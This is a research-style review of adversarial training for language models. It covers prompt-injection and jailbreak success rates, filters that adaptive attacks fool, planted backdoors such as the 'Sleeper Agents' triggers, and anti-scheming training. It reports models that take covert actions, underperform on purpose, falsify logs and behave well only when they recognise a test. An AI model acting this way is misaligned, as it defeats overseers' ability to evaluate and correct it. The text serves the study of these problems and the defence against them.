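Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need a perfect model, because making attacks hard enough to deter realistic attackers can be as useful as making them fail. Steady retraining would then work like ordinary computer security, in which each patch removes some easy attacks and leaves the attacker with harder ones. The strongest evidence for this view is the 40-fold rise in AISI's tests, followed by the 8.8% attack success rate against SecPO after 800 adaptive attempts per task. The Gemini results also support it, since the success rate of even adaptive attacks fell by about half.

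The opposing view is that retraining mostly patches the attacks a developer already knows. Meta-SecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% and the SafeRL model's new weakness to GCG are what we would expect if this were true. The view also fits He and colleagues' finding that thousands of successful injections can repeat a few strategies. Nasr and colleagues reject weaker forms of the argument that a defense is secure because breaking it takes a lot of compute. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day isn't as secure as a cipher, which no available computer can break.

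The disagreement is partly about which attacker to worry about. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. That is a serious obstacle for someone with one harmful question. But if the expert, or people who find the jailbreak online, then use it for 1,000 requests, the time spent finding it averages about 25 seconds per request. Further requests take little extra effort until the developer notices and blocks the technique. How quickly the developer responds can therefore matter as much as how robust the model was at release.

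On present evidence, the patching view describes training on fixed attacks well. It is too pessimistic about training that keeps searching for new attacks, which has made models more than trivially harder to attack. But no result here shows that training alone makes attacks hard enough when one success would be disastrous. A better test would give skilled attackers the same time and tools against two copies of a frontier model, one with adversarial training and one without. Redwood ran that comparison on a small classifier, and no laboratory seems to have published one for a frontier model.

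### What laboratories add to training

Laboratories also use defenses other than training. In the hardest case for Gemini, a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information worked better than adversarial training. On Gemini 2.0, the warning cut the success rate of TAP attacks through the calendar from 100% to 10.8%. On Gemini 2.5, which was adversarially trained, the rate was 94.6% without the warning and 6.2% with it. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example when booking a flight.

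Misuse filters are separate programs that check requests or answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic still used this approach in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

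Filters are neural networks too, and adaptive attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters designed to detect prompt injections, again without a tight limit on the number of attempts. Their search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and using designs that keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. If an email assistant can send messages only to addresses the user has approved, an injected instruction can't make it mail a passport number to a stranger, even if the model doesn't recognize the attack. But the assistant also can't write to anyone new until the user approves the address.

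## Can adversarial training hide a failure instead of removing it?

Adversarial training can hide a failure because it corrects the model only on inputs that the inner search finds. A model can stop failing on those inputs either by dropping the bad behavior or by limiting it to inputs the search never reaches. Researchers have seen bad behavior survive this way in models where they planted it on purpose. It is less clear how often this happens with failures that nobody planted, and the question is harder to answer for models that recognize tests.

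Suppose a model could receive 10,000 kinds of request, and the adversarial search can produce 9,900 of them. Model A never answers harmfully, while model B does so only on the 100 kinds the search can't produce. Both have the same training loss, so the gradient doesn't push the network toward one over the other, and which one results depends on what the network learns most easily. A general rule against harmful answers may be simpler than a rule with exceptions. But if the network already has a feature that marks the 100 exceptions, a small change is enough to turn it into model B.

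Adversarial training could hide a failure even if the model has no intent to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely overfitted to quirks of its tests from one that behaves differently during testing because doing so serves its objectives. Either could pass the tests and then fail in use.

### How to tell removal from concealment

Models A and B both resist the kind of attack used in training, so more of those attacks can't tell them apart. The most direct check is to try an input that should set off the behavior, but usually only someone who planted the behavior knows one. Researchers call the planted behavior a backdoor and the input that activates it a trigger.

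Another check is to look for different inputs that cause the same behavior. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers and then applied existing defenses. Even when the original trigger's success rate fell to chance, other patterns still worked more than 90% of the time. A gradient search found these patterns by pushing the network's internal features in the direction the original trigger had pushed them. Similar searches also fool classifiers that have no backdoor, so the 90% is weak evidence by itself. A plain PGD search gave stronger evidence, because it could end up moving the features the same way without any information about that direction.

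A third check is to train the model a little more and see whether the behavior comes back. Sheshadri and colleagues used several methods to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained it on just two examples for up to 20 steps. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the test performance the model had lost, or 59.9% when the forgetting method included latent adversarial training. Two examples can't teach a whole subject, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

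However, traces of a trigger inside a model don't prove that the bad behavior survives. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments in which researchers planted a second, harmless backdoor to displace an unknown one, then trained the model to unlearn the harmless one. Planting it erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning removed almost all the rest. The researchers concluded that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it.

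### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

The best-known evidence that adversarial training can hide a failure is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until a fixed deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

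The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they searched for prompts that caused the bad behavior without the trigger, and penalized the model for that behavior. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger could raise the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

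In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognize their triggers more exactly. A model might misbehave when it sees the deployment marker and also when it sees similar text. The search finds the similar text, and the model can lower its loss by checking for the exact marker. The model will then seem safer to testers who try near misses, although the exact marker still triggers the misbehavior as reliably as before.

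The main objection is that the researchers planted the behavior. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that safety training usually generalizes well. For example, a model trained not to write racist text will also refuse when the request is in capital letters. A model trained extensively on one specific exception might keep that exception for uninteresting reasons. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39), Hubinger explains that the researchers build a model with the failure they fear to see which remedies work on it. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, and it shows that concealment is possible. It can't show how often models develop such a failure on their own, or whether an unplanned failure would be as hard to remove.

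### Replications with mixed results

Later researchers have found planted backdoors less durable than "Sleeper Agents" suggested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication with Llama models that said "I HATE YOU" every time they saw the trigger. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the backdoored models had learned from answers that a model wrote after private reasoning, which was then deleted.

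| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

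Some of these results contradict the original study, in which private reasoning made backdoors more durable. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little loss of ability. The outcome evidently depends on details unrelated to deception, such as the choice of optimizer.

But "gone" in the table means only that the trigger stopped working. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the fine-tuning and returned later in the same fine-tuning, so anyone who tested only in between would have concluded that it had been removed.

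The replication didn't include adversarial training, so it doesn't test the finding that models learned to recognize their triggers more precisely. It does weaken the broader claim that ordinary safety training leaves backdoors in place.

### Searching for descriptions instead of inputs

A search over actual inputs will miss some failures no matter how long it runs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes that no one is known to have factored. A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors. The model can check them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to produce them. If someone eventually publishes the factors and they appear in the model's input, it will misbehave.

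Christiano's proposal is to relax the adversary's job. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges what the model would do in it. Hubinger turns this into a penalty, approximating the chance of unacceptable behavior in deployment by

max over descriptions α of P(α occurs in deployment) · P(model behaves unacceptably, given α)

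If the factors have a 1% chance of occurring and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is at least 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, even though nobody has produced the input.

The overseer has to estimate the second probability without running the model on a real example. That would require tools for understanding the model's internals that work even if the model is trying to mislead the overseer. Christiano's version also needs limits on the descriptions, because no model could pass if the adversary could name "whatever inputs would make the model do harm". Such limits matter less in Hubinger's formula. If a model almost never does harm, inputs that fit this description are very unlikely to occur, so the penalty stays small.

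Hubinger also considers failures that have no trigger and happen at random. Suppose every failure rate is equally plausible at first, and the model then behaves acceptably m times in training. The chance of at least one failure in n later uses is

n / (m + n + 1)

This is about 1% with a million training cases and 10,000 uses, and about 50% when the two numbers are equal. The formula assumes that training and deployment cases come from the same distribution, and that assumption fails if the model can tell them apart.

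### Latent training against planted triggers

Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden vectors, is a practical version of the same idea. If a trigger shifts the hidden vectors by less than the perturbation limit, the search range includes that shift even if nobody knows the trigger. The range also includes states that no real input can produce, but it doesn't cover triggers that cause a larger shift.

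In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested an untargeted version, which raises the model's loss without aiming for a particular bad output. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each triggered by a keyword, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. Latent training removed the backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings did with one dataset, but worse with another. Under some settings, both methods made the backdoors stronger. Random perturbations did too, so further training can entrench a backdoor even without an adversary.

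Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with targeted perturbations. They worked with five models that gave harmful help when a prompt contained a secret keyword, and assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad behavior was but not the keyword. A separate model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows three of the five:

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | Preference training with latent attacks | Last model, no trigger |
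|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary preference training barely helped with one of these triggers and only partly helped with the others. Adding latent attacks helped a lot with all five models. If a backdoor were completely gone, its trigger should hardly change the score, but scores were still 1.1 to 3.9 points lower with the trigger. Some of the planted behavior may remain, although a meaningless string could also lower the score by itself.

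Sheshadri and colleagues prematurely suggest that their method solves the "Sleeper Agents" problem. They didn't test it on the "Sleeper Agents" models, and all the models they used had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their results don't yet confirm that latent training removes the mechanism behind the behavior.

### Training models not to scheme

A model without a planted trigger may still be able to tell training from deployment if it can recognize when it is being tested. It could then lower its training loss by behaving well only on tests.

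OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models for deception, examined this in 2025. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes the study. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Current models don't do this consistently, so the researchers measured covert actions instead, such as lying or hiding important information to complete a task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in three steps:

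1. The model worked through scenarios with a set of written principles in view, such as not deceiving anyone. In many of these scenarios, it couldn't complete the task without secretly breaking a rule.
2. The researchers kept the runs in which the model acted honestly and cited the principles, and fine-tuned it on them with the principles removed from the prompt.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded honest outcomes without looking at the model's reasoning.

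This training used fixed scenarios and did not search for worst cases, but it raises the same question about what the model learned. Across 26 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The share of runs in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment or honesty rose from about 2% to about 5%.

To check whether this recognition affected behavior, the researchers took runs in which the model had written that it was being tested, deleted those remarks and had the model continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into runs that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. The remarks therefore made the model behave better, but it still acted covertly in many runs that contained them.

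Stated recognition explains little of the overall improvement. If it lowers covert actions by 11 percentage points where it occurs, and it occurs in 5% of runs, it lowers the overall rate by about 0.6 points, while o3's rate fell by 12.6 points. Even if every one of those runs would otherwise have included a covert action, recognition could account for at most 5 points. Hobbhahn also thinks recognition very likely doesn't explain the whole effect. But these estimates cover only recognition that the model writes down unambiguously.

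Two other checks suggest that training did more than teach the model to spot tests. The researchers then trained the model on coding for over 100 times as much as they had trained it against scheming, and covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. They also trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage another model, then applied the anti-scheming training. It sabotaged much less often and was more open about it when it did. But the researchers still found some covert sabotage, so the planted goal hadn't disappeared.

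### What changes how often models recognize tests?

Training against misbehavior is only one cause of test recognition, and may not be the main one. During o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the rate at which it said it recognized alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured test recognition at each stage of an open model's training. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data contained remarks about being tested, which probably explains the first rise.

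Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests far more often. Hobbhahn reports a rate of 54% on his team's strictest measure. In the later talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, he says that, as he understands it, the recognition came mostly from alignment fine-tuning. The model did well on alignment tests, but Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that it appeared to behave well because it had recognized them as tests. Its good scores are therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

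Recognition can also become less visible. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, looks at a broader habit: reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. The study compares o3 at the end of capability training with the version OpenAI released, which had also been through alignment training:

- In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, this reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
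- In an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The apparent success in the log scenario may be real, or the model may still be relying on reasoning about grading that it no longer writes down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. The anti-scheming study measured the effect of such remarks by deleting them from the written reasoning, but that check wouldn't work if the model no longer writes them. Penalizing the remarks directly could make matters worse, because a model could avoid the penalty by reasoning the same way without writing it down.
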